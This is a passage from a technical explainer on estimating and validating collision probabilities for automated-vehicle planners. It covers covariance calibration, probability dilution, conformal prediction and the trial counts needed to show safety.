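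Requiring certainty that no collision can occur makes the ego vehicle cautious. Suppose a car is waiting 3 metres from the ego vehicle's path and could pull out at 3 metres per second squared, reaching the path in 1.4 seconds. The ego vehicle approaches at 9 metres per second and can stop within 8.5 metres. From the last point where it can still stop, it has to drive 8.5 metres to the other car's path and another 6.5 to clear it, which takes 1.7 seconds. No other constant speed brings this below 1.66 seconds, because at lower speeds the ego vehicle needs less distance to stop but takes longer to clear the path. No constant speed therefore guarantees that it can pass the waiting car safely. Trevisan and colleagues describe the same difficulty in crowds as the "frozen robot" problem.

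Designers can shrink the reachable sets by assuming that drivers obey traffic rules, for example that the waiting car gives way. The guarantee then depends on that assumption. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that engineers at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, states such assumptions explicitly. For a car at speed $v_r$ behind another at speed $v_f$, it requires a gap of at least

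$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and must then brake at $b_r$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. If both cars are travelling at 9 metres per second and $a$, $b_r$ and $b_f$ are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be 9.7 metres for a response time of 0.5 seconds and 17.0 metres for a response time of one second. The rule therefore depends on assumptions about human behaviour, as a forecast does.

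RSS also makes the rear car responsible for keeping its distance. In the earlier braking example, the follower was only 7 metres behind, closer than these values allow. If the ego vehicle braked hard and the follower hit it, the follower would be at fault under RSS, but the rules would not prevent the collision. A planner could use a collision probability to recognise this risk and brake more gently if it had room.

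Link and colleagues say that methods with formal guarantees, including RSS, may be too conservative or slow to compute. A planner can still combine these methods with probabilities by ranking candidates by risk and then requiring that the chosen one always leaves a way to stop under the worst-case assumptions. As a simpler safeguard, Trevisan and colleagues' planner includes an immediate stop among the candidates in every round.

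Reachable sets can also save computing time. *Density-based Stochastic Reachability Computation for Occupancy Prediction in Automated Driving* (2020), which treats the two vehicles as independent, notes that the collision probability can be above zero only if the regions where their densities are positive intersect. A planner could therefore skip the collision calculation for any road user whose reachable set stays clear of the candidate. A Gaussian alone does not allow this, because its density is positive everywhere, including places no car could reach in time.

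*Conservative collision prediction and avoidance for stochastic trajectories* (2014) used an upper bound on the collision probability that requires means and standard deviations but holds for any distribution. Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of this kind. For the two cars in one lane with a mean distance of 10 metres between their centres, the bound is 24 per cent without correlation and 6 per cent with a correlation of 0.8, compared with Gaussian probabilities of 3.9 and 0.004 per cent. Correlation therefore still lowers the estimated risk without the Gaussian assumption, but by a factor of four instead of about a thousand.

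## When the predicted covariances are wrong

Even Cantelli's inequality relies on the predicted standard deviation. If the forecaster predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 metres instead of 2.8 for the gap between the two cars in one lane, the supposed upper bound is 1 per cent, below the true overlap probability of 3.9 per cent. Such mistakes affect every other way of computing a collision probability, so designers have to check the covariances themselves.

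### Testing a covariance

Testing a covariance takes many scenes, because each recording supplies only one error. Let $\mathbf e$ be the recorded position minus the predicted mean, with $k$ coordinates. The normalised squared error is

$$q=\mathbf e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf e.$$

If the errors are Gaussian and $\Sigma$ is right, $q$ follows a chi-square distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of $k$ squared independent standard normal variables. The mean of this distribution is $k$, so $q$ should average 2 for one car's position and 4 for a pair. A higher average means the forecaster is overconfident and its covariances are too small, while a lower average means it is underconfident.

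Coverage tests also use $q$. For one car, 39 per cent of outcomes should fall inside the one-sigma ellipse, where $q\le1$, and 99 per cent inside the three-sigma ellipse, where $q\le9$. For a pair of cars, the figures are 9 and 94 per cent. NASA devotes an appendix of its handbook on satellite collision risk to checking whether covariances are realistic.

Displacement error, the usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy, depends only on the predicted means, so doubling every standard deviation leaves it unchanged. *CovarianceNet* (Postnikov, Gamayunov and Ferrer, 2021) reports both displacement error and coverage on recordings of pedestrians.

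| Forecaster | Average displacement error | Inside one-sigma ellipse | Inside three-sigma ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.71 m | 50% | 56% |
| Social-LSTM | 1.09 m | 5% | 22% |
| CovarianceNet | 1.39 m | 51% | 94% |
| Correct Gaussian | – | 39% | 99% |

The forecaster with the largest displacement error had the most realistic covariances. The comparison disadvantages Trajectron++, because Postnikov and colleagues drew its ellipses from only the most probable of its 25 Gaussians. Its 50 per cent coverage is also an average of values that were too high early in the forecast and too low at the end, so designers should test each future instant separately. Too many outcomes fall inside CovarianceNet's inner ellipse and too few inside its outer one, which suggests that the real errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

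MAP-Former is trained to maximise the log-likelihood, which combines accuracy and calibration in one number. For one car, the average loss (the negative log-likelihood) rises by 1.61 if the predicted standard deviations are half their true size and by 0.64 if they are twice their true size. The log-likelihood is therefore useful for comparing forecasters on the same scenes, but a single value doesn't show whether a covariance is too large or too small.

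Collision probabilities need a test of their own, against events that either happened or did not. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a collision as 1 and no collision as 0. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $\hat p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p)+(\hat p-p)^2.$$

For rare events, the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities adds almost nothing to the expected Brier score. If the true probability is 0.1 per cent, a planner that always predicts zero has an expected score of 0.001000, and one that predicts the true probability has 0.000999. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates good predictions from bad ones more clearly. With the same true probability, predicting one in a million instead of one in a thousand raises the expected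 log loss from 0.0079 to 0.0138.

### A separate test for the cross-covariance

A forecaster can pass every test on single cars and still predict the wrong cross-covariance. Suppose the errors for two cars in one lane each have a standard deviation of 2 metres, as predicted, and a correlation of 0.8, but the forecaster predicts no correlation. The average of $q$ for the pair is still what it would be if the forecast were correct. That average equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the true covariance matrix, and when the predicted cross-covariance is zero, the true cross-covariance doesn't affect the trace.

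The normalised squared error of the relative position reveals the mistake. With $\mathbf e_r=\mathbf e_2-\mathbf e_1$, it is

$$q_r=\mathbf e_r^{\top}\Sigma_r^{-1}\mathbf e_r.$$

The forecaster predicts a variance of 8 square metres for the gap when the true variance is 1.6, so $q_r$ averages 0.2 along the road instead of 1. In the opposite case, the forecaster predicts a correlation of 0.8 when there is none, and $q_r$ averages 5. This second mistake is the dangerous one because the planner computes an overlap probability of 0.004 per cent when the true probability is 3.9 per cent.

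For cars on crossing paths, the average of $q_r$ can also look right when the cross-covariance is missing, because the correlation changes only the off-diagonal entry of $\Sigma_r$. MAP-Former's factors $L$ and $D$ allow a more complete test. Multiplying the pair's error by $L^{-1}$ and dividing each entry by the square root of the matching entry of $D$ gives four numbers. If the predicted matrix is right, the square of each number has an average of 1, and the product of any two has an average of zero. In the crossing example, with a true correlation of 0.8 and a predicted one of zero, the product of the two cars' numbers would average 0.8.

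Designers can also compare the average log-likelihood with and without the predicted cross-covariances. A correct correlation of 0.8 should raise it by 0.51 per pair. If the improvement is zero or negative on new scenes, marginal forecasts are the better input for the planner. Designers should compute all these averages separately for following, merging and crossing, since correlations that are too high in one could offset correlations that are too low in another.

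### Probability dilution

An overconfident forecast can hide a danger by ruling it out. A very uncertain forecast can also hide one through probability dilution, where it spreads the probability so thinly that little of it falls on a collision.

Suppose the predicted mean positions of two road users are a distance $d$ apart, and their relative position has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both directions. They collide if their centres come within a combined radius $R$. If $R$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the density hardly varies over the colliding positions, and the overlap probability is roughly that density times the area $\pi R^2$:

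$$P\approx\frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\,e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

Setting the derivative of $\ln P$ with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives

$$-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}+\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^4}=0,\qquad \sigma=\frac{d}{\sqrt2},\qquad P_{\max}\approx\frac{R^2}{e\,d^2}.$$

With $d=10$ metres and $R=2$ metres, the peak is 1.5 per cent.

| Standard deviation | Overlap probability |
|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.13% |
| 5 m | 1.1% |
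| 7.1 m | 1.5% |
| 10 m | 1.2% |
| 20 m | 0.44% |
| 40 m | 0.12% |

The probabilities in the first and last rows are almost equal, even though there is good reason to expect a miss at 3 metres, while at 40 metres the other road user's future position is very uncertain.

A planner with a 5 per cent limit would accept this candidate in every row. More data could bring the mean positions closer together, but even if they coincided ($d=0$), the collision probability would be $1-e^{-R^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. This is below 5 per cent whenever $\sigma$ is above 6.2 metres, and only 2 per cent when $\sigma$ is 10 metres.

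Dilution occurs because the set of colliding positions is bounded. Xu and colleagues' formula replaces that set with an unbounded half-plane, so its result keeps rising towards 50 per cent as uncertainty grows. For this example, it gives 13 per cent at an uncertainty of 7.1 metres and 34 per cent at 20 metres. This protects against dilution, but the vehicle would stop for road users who are very unlikely to be in its way.

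### Satellites and false confidence

Satellite operators met this problem first. They track objects a few metres across with errors of hundreds of metres, so their collision probabilities are nearly always diluted. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) calculated how often NASA's threshold for high-risk encounters, a collision probability of 0.044 per cent, would flag two satellites that were about to collide. If the standard deviation is 10 times the combined radius, the threshold flags 91 per cent of head-on collisions. At 20 times the radius it flags 65 per cent, and above 34 times it flags none. For a combined radius of 5 metres, 34 times is a standard deviation of about 170 metres.

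Balch and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by random motion from uncertainty caused by measurement error. If a faulty thruster pushes a satellite in a random direction, a stronger push makes it less likely to hit another satellite directly ahead. Measuring the same two orbits with a worse radar can increase the computed uncertainty just as much, but it doesn't change whether the satellites will collide.

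Their false confidence theorem generalises the point. It applies to any method that turns data into a probability density for a fixed unknown quantity. For any probability below 1, there is a false statement about the quantity to which the method will almost always assign at least that probability. The theorem requires only that the density has no infinite peaks. The proof draws a region around the true value so small that it almost always receives very little probability, so the false statement that the true value lies outside the region receives nearly all the probability. "No collision" can be a statement of this kind, because a collision occupies a small region of the possible relative positions. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem (2018)* shows that the effect also appears in a classical statistical problem related to Fieller's theorem, which concerns ratios of unknown means.

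Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, replied that confidence distributions can avoid the problem for collisions. A confidence distribution assigns confidence to possible distances so that 90 per cent intervals contain the true distance 90 per cent of the time. In their example, two satellites will collide if they come within 2 units of each other, and the true distance is 1.99. The measured distance is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The usual calculation gives a collision probability of just under 5 per cent, while the confidence distribution assigns 22 per cent to a collision. However, the 22 per cent measures how compatible the data are with a collision, not how often collisions occur, so a planner can't multiply it by a severity to get an expected harm.

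The two sides also disagree about how dilution relates to false confidence. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference (2016)* treats dilution as a special case of false confidence. Lee and Lee (2025) argue that the two are distinct in *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution*. A confidence distribution can still assign high confidence to some false statements, but the confidence it assigns to a collision does not shrink to zero as the noise grows, and this is the property an operator needs.

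NASA's analysts accept that a low diluted probability does not prove safety, but they still use it to decide when to move a satellite. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019) compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not next to each other, but nobody has checked. The analysts argue that a manoeuvre has downsides and needs positive evidence, especially since about 95 per cent of potential collisions involve debris too small to track. Two days ahead, the collision probability exceeded a limit of 0.01 per cent in 48 of about 11,000 past encounters. Using the highest probability that any scaling of the covariance could give would have flagged 95. Keeping the satellite out of a 95 per cent uncertainty ellipse, which is close to what Balch and colleagues recommend, would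 have flagged 364.

That argument only partly applies to driving. A car can often slow down slightly with little downside and keep taking measurements as it does. But judging by the satellite figures, a planner that reacted to every poorly observed road user would brake constantly.

According to *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, by Morris, Hejduk and Newman, the usual calculation gives a true frequency of collisions only if all relative positions are equally common before any measurement. Nobody has shown this for satellites, and it is plainly false for cars, which keep to lanes and often head for the same point. A forecaster that learns from outcomes can learn the real distribution, including the effect of noisy sensors if its training data contain the same noise. If it is calibrated, a low collision probability from a wide forecast is correct on average over similar scenes.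 This doesn't hold if engineers train a network on clean drone recordings and then add a sensor covariance to its output.

### A robot with deliberately wrong covariances

In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens tested what wrong covariances do to a planner. A simulated robot drove 36 metres along a corridor without landmarks, among pedestrians who reacted to it. The planner combined the covariance of the robot's own estimated position (localisation) with that of each pedestrian's forecast, treating them as independent. The experimenters made each covariance either too small or too large and ran about 100 trials per combination. These are the results for the densest scene:

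| Prediction covariance | Localisation covariance | Runs reaching the goal | Mean speed | Predicted risk | Time steps in collision | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| too small | too small | 87.7% | 0.80 m/s | 0.09% | 4.8% | 0.047 | 1.04 |
| too small | too large | 47.3% | 0.80 m/s | 0.04% | 5.3% | 0.053 | 1.16 |
| too large | too small | 95.4% | 0.72 m/s | 1.59% | 4.1% | 0.035 | 0.13 |
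| too large | too large | 67.3% | 0.80 m/s | 0.76% | 4.8% | 0.045 | 0.20 |

(A "collision" here means that a circle of radius 0.3 metres around the robot overlapped one of 0.5 metres around a pedestrian, so many were close passes.)

Serfling and colleagues attribute the results in the last two rows to dilution. When both covariances are too large, the probability spreads out, the predicted risk halves, and the robot speeds up when it should be careful. The rise in speed is consistent with this explanation.

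Dilution does not account for the first two rows, where the prediction covariance was tiny. The same change in localisation cut the success rate by 40 percentage points there, compared with 28 in the last two rows. The robot's speed stayed the same, and the predicted risk was already so close to zero that a further fall could hardly have affected the planner. The pattern was the same in the medium-density scene, where the success rate fell by 15 points when the prediction covariance was too small and by 7 when it was too large. Something other than dilution must therefore explain much of the harm.

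Poor localisation is a likely cause. The experimenters changed the noise settings of the program that estimates the robot's position. These settings affect the estimate as well as its reported covariance. In a corridor without landmarks, assuming too much motion noise may have made the estimate less accurate. A robot with a wrong position estimate can miss its goal or misjudge its distance from people, whatever risk it calculates.

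The fall in predicted risk may also come partly from how the planner calculates it. According to the published formula, the planner samples points only up to 0.4 metres beyond its candidates' positions. The risk in the table is for the next 0.05 seconds, when all candidates are still in nearly the same place. Within such a small area, a wider localisation covariance always lowers the probability that the robot covers a given point. The computed risk would therefore fall wherever the pedestrians were, and it fell by about half in both pairs of runs.

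All four predicted risks were also lower than the observed share of time steps in collision, by a factor of 2.6 in the best case and more than 100 in the worst. Even the planner whose prediction covariance was too large therefore underestimated its collision risk. The predicted risks and observed shares come only from runs that reached the goal, which excludes more than half of the runs in the second row. The Brier scores are close to the score for always predicting zero, while the log loss differs by a factor of nine between the best and worst rows.

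The experiment supports the warning that larger covariances do not always make a planner safer, but it does not separate dilution from other possible causes. A cleaner test would keep the position estimates fixed and rescale only the covariances the planner receives. None of the settings involved a cross-covariance.

### Missing modes and unfamiliar scenes

A covariance cannot make up for a missing mode. Mode collapse occurs when a forecaster predicts only the most likely future, or blends two futures into one that nobody would follow. In the earlier roundabout example, losing the mode in which the entering car goes first would lower the computed overlap probability from 12 to 0.1 per cent.

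Hugenholtz (2024), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, tested four joint forecasters on nuScenes for this failure. The test used only pairs of vehicles that start on different paths and reach a shared stretch of road within six seconds of each other. For each pair, it compared the direction in which the vehicles turn around each other in the forecast and in the recording. When the paths cross, this direction shows which vehicle goes first. To avoid easy cases, the test stopped counting forecasts once the order of passing had become inevitable.

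The forecasters showed mode collapse. They correctly predicted which car would go first more often as the vehicles approached each other, but in some cases they were still wrong just before the interaction. Hugenholtz also illustrates how two forecasts can have similar final displacement errors even though only one gets the order right.

A test of the average error can show that a forecast is wrong without showing that a mode is missing. Suppose that the entering car is 8 metres further along its path in the missing mode than in the remaining one, and that the standard deviation within each mode is 2 metres. The normalised squared error along the path then averages 5.8 instead of 1. An engineer who saw only this average might multiply the variance by 5.8. That would correct the average, but the forecast would become a wide bell curve centred on where the car waits, with much of its probability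 in places where the car never is.

In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that training for low displacement error makes such failures more likely. Ordinary driving dominates the average error, they say, so forecasts become too smooth in rare dangerous scenes and can hide a real collision risk. They use this argument to motivate their own approach but do not measure the effect.

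Forecasts can also go wrong when traffic differs from the training data. *When Environments Shift (2026)* lists traffic density, visibility, social norms and the couplings between road users as things that may change. A change in the couplings would affect pair forecasts most. In a town where drivers leave larger gaps and react later, the correlation between a leader and a follower might be much weaker than on German roundabouts. If each car's own uncertainty were still the same, tests on single cars would not detect the problem.

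### Recalibration

The simplest correction is to multiply every covariance by one factor, chosen so that the normalised squared error has the right average on held-out scenes. This works if all the uncertainties are too small or too large by the same proportion, but it leaves every correlation unchanged.

In the earlier example of two cars in one lane, the predicted correlation is now 0.8 and the true one is zero. The normalised squared error of their two positions along the road averages 5.6 instead of 2, so recalibration multiplies the predicted covariance by 2.8. This raises each car's variance from 4 square metres, which was correct, to 11.1. The variance of the gap rises from 1.6 to 4.4, still well below the true 8. The planner therefore computes an overlap probability of 0.9 per cent instead of 3.9, even though the average error for the pair now equals the expected 2.

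A better correction uses the four rescaled errors from the cross-covariance test. If their average squares and products form a matrix $S$, the corrected covariance is

$$\Sigma'=L\,D^{1/2}\,S\,D^{1/2}L^{\top}.$$

If the matrix was already right, $S$ is the identity matrix and nothing changes. In the example, $S$ reduces the correlation to zero and restores both variances to 4. Because $S$ is an average, different kinds of interaction and different times ahead need separate values of $S$, each estimated from enough recorded scenes. The correction can't add a missing mode or account for traffic unlike the calibration data.

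### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids relying on the covariance altogether. It uses past errors to draw a region that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, however poor the forecaster is. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the standard version for trajectories. For each of $N$ recorded trajectories kept out of training, the program notes the largest distance between forecast and reality at any instant. It sorts these $N$ scores and takes number

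$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as a radius, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recordings and $\alpha=0.05$, that is the 95th smallest score. A tube of this radius around the next forecast contains the whole real trajectory with a probability of at least 95 per cent. If the planned vehicle never touches another road user whose centre is anywhere in the tube, the collision probability for the whole trajectory is at most 5 per cent. Because the score already covers all instants, the planner doesn't need to add up their probabilities.

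The 95 per cent coverage is an average over scenes. If nine scenes in ten are easy and the tube covers 99 per cent of outcomes in them, coverage in the remaining tenth, perhaps the merges, could be as low as 59 per cent. The coverage is also averaged over possible sets of recordings. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) therefore uses a stricter guarantee for the one set a designer has. By its formula, about one in ten sets of 99 recordings yields a tube that covers less than 92 per cent of future outcomes. A small allowed risk $\alpha$ also requires many recordings, since the radius is infinite unless $N+1$ is at least $1/\alpha$.

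A tube can reject candidates but not rank them, because every candidate that avoids it gets the same 5 per cent bound. It also does not use information about how errors vary together. A designer could combine the two methods by using the square root of $q_r$ as the score. The pair covariance would then determine the region's shape, and the recordings would determine its size. A wrong cross-covariance would make the region larger than necessary, but the guarantee would still hold.

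The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new scene and the recorded ones could swap places without changing the probabilities. Road users who react to the ego vehicle break this condition. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car. Recordings of this don't show what the pedestrian will do if the car accelerates. The problem is also circular, because a smaller tube lets the car drive faster, which changes the pedestrian's behaviour and therefore the correct size of the tube.

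Their solution changes the plan in small steps. The car starts with a radius known to be large enough, drives the resulting plan repeatedly and calibrates a new radius $q_j$ from what pedestrians did. Before it switches from plan $\pi_j$ to $\pi_{j+1}$, it adds a margin for their possible reaction:

$$r_{j+1}=q_j+\beta\,\lVert\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert.$$

$\beta$ limits how many metres a pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the car's controls. If $\beta$ is 0.4 metres for each metre per second squared, and the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.5 metres per second squared, the margin is 0.2 metres. With a valid $\beta$, every intermediate plan keeps its guarantee, as does the final one. The method worked in simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter.

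There may be no useful value of $\beta$ for real traffic. A driver waiting at a roundabout either enters or keeps waiting, and a slightly slower approach by the ego vehicle can change that decision and move the driver's future position by many metres. A $\beta$ large enough to allow for that change would produce a margin too wide for practical driving.

Binny and Dixit also recalibrate repeatedly but add no such margin. They prove that the radius stabilises if each change in it causes a smaller change in the next one, and their safety guarantee applies once it has stabilised. Before then, the vehicle uses a tube calibrated for behaviour of other road users that its new plan has already changed. In simulations with two and three interacting road users, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6 per cent compared with other conformal planners.

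## What evidence would justify relying on the estimate

Checking whether a predicted tube contains 95 per cent of real trajectories is a useful test of a forecaster, but nobody would allow a car on the road if one trajectory in twenty could end in a collision. Before relying on collision probabilities, a manufacturer needs to know whether they are accurate, whether they lead the planner to choose safer trajectories, and whether the vehicle as a whole is safe enough.

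Evidence for one of these claims may do little to support the others. Accurate probabilities may not improve a planner, just as perfect forecasts did little for the planners that Distelzweig and colleagues tested. A planner can also do well with inaccurate probabilities. If every probability is ten times too high, the candidate with the lowest estimate is still the safest. Schmerling points out that a planner that only compares trajectories needs correct relative probabilities, while one that enforces a limit on collision probability needs correct absolute values. A vehicle whose new planner drives more safely than the old one may still be unsafe, for example because its sensors miss pedestrians at night.

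### How many trials a small probability takes

If each of $n$ independent trials has a collision probability of $p$, the probability of seeing no collision is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty follows from

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ trials produce no collisions, the collision rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes three million trials without a collision, or 4.7 million if one collision occurs.

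The trials must also be independent. A planner that replans ten times per second makes 36,000 rounds of estimates per hour, but dozens of them may concern the same car at the same junction. Trials run on an older software version count only if later updates left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

In the earlier example of two cars in one lane with 10 metres between their centres, a modest amount of data could show that ignoring the cross-covariance exaggerates the danger, but not that the danger is as small as the correlated forecast implies. The overlap probability was 3.9 per cent without correlation and 0.004 per cent with a correlation of 0.8. Observing 77 such encounters without contact would be enough to reject the 3.9 per cent figure, but confirming a rate as low as 0.004 per cent would take about 75,000 encounters.

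At this level, small errors in the correlation greatly change the overlap probability. If the true correlation is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the probability is 0.06 per cent, 16 times as high. If the network predicts 0.9, the planner computes a probability of about one in 90 million, which is too small to check directly with any plausible number of encounters.

### The vehicle avoids the collisions it predicts

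In the earlier choice between keeping speed, braking and swerving, the planner estimated a collision probability of 3 per cent for keeping speed and 0.4 per cent for braking. Suppose it meets this situation 1,000 times, brakes every time and has four collisions. The log of these outcomes supports the estimate for braking. It cannot test the estimate for keeping speed, which was the reason for braking, because the planner never kept speed. The log would be the same if the true probability of a collision when keeping speed were zero or 30 per cent.

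An engineer could make the vehicle more dangerous by overlooking that the planner did not keep its speed. The planner predicted that keeping its speed would lead to 30 collisions in 1,000 encounters, and only four happened. The engineer might conclude that the estimate was more than seven times too high and scale it down from 3 to 0.4 per cent, below a limit of 1 per cent. The planner might then keep its speed, and if the original estimate was right, it would have about 30 collisions in the next 1,000 encounters.

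The same bias affects the cross-covariance. MAP-Former's matrices describe a human driver in the ego vehicle's place. When software drives, the ego vehicle's deviations from that forecast come from the planner. If the planner brakes whenever the car ahead hesitates, the two cars' motions will be strongly and positively correlated in its logs. A network retrained on these logs would predict that the gap rarely closes, even though it stays open only because the planner keeps braking.

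Small random variations in driving can supply some of the missing outcomes and help separate reactions from common causes, which ordinary recordings cannot do. Suppose the ego vehicle has a car 12 metres behind it, as in the earlier braking example, and a random number decides whether it speeds up or slows down by 0.5 metres per second squared. After two seconds, it is 1 metre ahead of or behind where it would have been. A red light cannot cause this difference, so any matching shift in the follower's position is a reaction. If the follower's position has a standard deviation of 4 metres, about 6,000 encounters would determine $\beta$, the follower's shift per metre, to within 0.1. That is enough to distinguish overlap probabilities of 12 and 36 per cent in the earlier table, provided that drivers react to hard braking in the same proportion as to gentle braking. Nobody can test that assumption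 with small variations, and deliberately braking hard in front of people on a public road would be unacceptable.

### The lowest of many estimates

Even if each estimate is right on average, the lowest of them is usually too low. Suppose fifteen candidates all have a true collision probability of 1 per cent, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 per cent. The planner chooses the candidate with the lowest estimate. All fifteen estimates are 1.5 per cent only once in 32,768 cases, so the chosen candidate's estimate is almost always 0.5 per cent, half its true collision probability.

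In that example the planner only underestimates the risk, because all the candidates are equally safe. When some estimates are less reliable than others, it also chooses worse candidates. Suppose one ordinary candidate has a true collision probability of 0.5 per cent, which the planner estimates correctly, and fourteen unusual candidates each have a true probability of 2 per cent. The estimate for each unusual candidate is 0.1 per cent one time in ten and 2.2 per cent otherwise, so it is about right on average. If the errors are independent, at least one of the fourteen has a lower estimate than the ordinary candidate in 77 per cent of cases.

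| | Ordinary candidate | Candidate the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Average true probability | 0.5% | 1.7% |

A planner that ignored the estimates and always took the ordinary candidate would have less than a third as many collisions. Adding more unusual candidates would make the result worse. The effect is weaker when the candidates' errors are correlated, as they partly are when all the estimates come from one forecast, because an error that lowers every estimate equally doesn't change the ranking.

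Conditioning on the candidate creates errors that change the ranking. Suppose a network implies that a follower shifts by 0.8 metres for each metre that the ego vehicle departs from its forecast, but the follower actually shifts by 0.4 metres. The follower's predicted position is then wrong by 0.4 metres for a candidate that departs by 1 metre, and by 4 metres for one that departs by 10. The error favours the candidates that rely most on the other driver making room.

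A planner can reduce the bias by re-estimating the chosen candidate's collision probability with fresh random samples. This removes the part that comes from sampling, but any errors in the forecaster remain. A forecaster with a different design and different training data would be a better check. Engineers should also test calibration separately on the candidates that the planner chose, since good calibration over all candidates can hide poor calibration among those.

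### Recordings, shadow operation and near misses

Replaying recorded traffic is the easiest test to run. As long as the ego vehicle follows its recorded trajectory, replay can test the whole pair density, including whether the two cars' errors vary together as predicted. The test is no longer fair when the planner chooses a different trajectory, because the other cars still repeat their recorded motion, which in effect sets $\beta$ to zero. If the planner brakes hard, for example, the ego vehicle can be hit from behind by a car whose real driver would have slowed down. Replay would therefore favour marginal forecasts over conditional ones in this situation, however real drivers react.

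In shadow operation, the software runs in a car that a person drives, without controlling it. This is probably the best source of data on cross-covariances. The errors come from the car's own sensors instead of a drone, so they include localisation errors that cancel in the relative position. The human driver also behaves like the drivers in MAP-Former's training data. A manufacturer could collect encounters in each new town and check whether correlations from German roundabouts still hold there. But human drivers avoid collisions, so shadow operation yields few outcomes for dangerous candidate trajectories. It also can't show whether two cars slowed down together because one reacted to the other.

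Near misses are much more common than collisions, so they provide a quicker test of a correlation. For the two cars in one lane, a near miss is a gap of less than 2 metres between the bumpers (7 metres between the centres), including collisions. The Gaussian forecast predicts near misses in 14 per cent of encounters without correlation and in 0.9 per cent with a correlation of 0.8. Twenty encounters without a near miss would reject the uncorrelated forecast with 95 per cent confidence.

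Near misses are much weaker evidence of how often collisions happen. With a correlation of 0.8, a Laplace density with the same variance as the Gaussian predicts near misses in 1.7 per cent of encounters, only twice the Gaussian's rate, but its collision probability is almost 50 times as high. Distinguishing the two near-miss rates would take roughly a thousand encounters. A planner that brakes to prevent predicted collisions also prevents many near misses, so its own logs give a biased near-miss rate as well.

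### Simulated traffic and rare events

Closed-loop simulation can show whether cross-covariances make a planner safer. The comparison should run two planners with the same forecaster, candidates and traffic, and set the cross-covariances to zero in one of them. Engineers should also adjust the planners' limits until both take the same time to reach their destinations, because a planner can avoid collisions by driving more slowly. If the collision rates were 2 and 4 per cent, about 1,100 independent runs per planner would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Many of the planner tests described earlier used 100 runs or fewer.

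The result is only as realistic as the simulated drivers. Rahmani and colleagues find that popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically replay recordings or control traffic with simple rules. The intelligent driver model reproduces overall traffic patterns but not the full variety of individual behaviour, which determines the correlations between cars. If every simulated driver follows the same formula with the same settings and no noise, the leader's motion determines the follower's. A planner that relies on followers reacting would do well in such traffic but could fail on the road. Rahmani and colleagues also say that traffic simulation needs "counterfactual validity under intervention", meaning that simulated drivers must respond realistically to actions that nobody took in the recordings.

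Low collision probabilities add a computing problem. To estimate a probability of 0.4 per cent with a standard error of a tenth of its value, ordinary sampling needs about 25,000 simulated futures. For one in a million it needs 100 million. Importance sampling needs far fewer. If the program draws the disturbances $\mathbf X_i$ from a collision-prone density $Q$ instead of the real density $P$, the estimate is

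$$\hat p=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(\mathbf X_i)\,\frac{P(\mathbf X_i)}{Q(\mathbf X_i)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of samples, and $f$ is 1 if the future ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. Schmerling builds $Q$ from several densities, each aimed at a likely type of collision. The original density $P$ can be one of them, so that the samples also include collisions the designer did not foresee.

Importance sampling estimates how often collisions happen under $P$ but cannot test whether $P$ is right. Suppose that in a simulated collision the rear car is 2.5 metres ahead of its forecast and the front car is 2.5 metres behind. If the forecaster predicts no correlation between the two errors, this collision gets 310 times as much weight as it would with a correlation of 0.8. If the cross-covariance is wrong, the estimate can therefore be very precise and still off by orders of magnitude. Importance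 sampling is useful for checking formulas, such as those that combine overlap probabilities over time.

### A separate check in the vehicle

An independent check while driving can limit the harm when the estimate is wrong, but it provides no evidence that the estimate is accurate. For example, the planner could reject any candidate that breaks a worst-case safety rule, however low its estimated collision probability.

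The benefit of the check depends on how independent it is of the planner's estimate. Suppose each misses one dangerous situation in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same situation once in a million. But if a tenth of the planner's misses happen because the sensors did not detect the other car, and the check uses the same sensors, both miss about one in 10,000.

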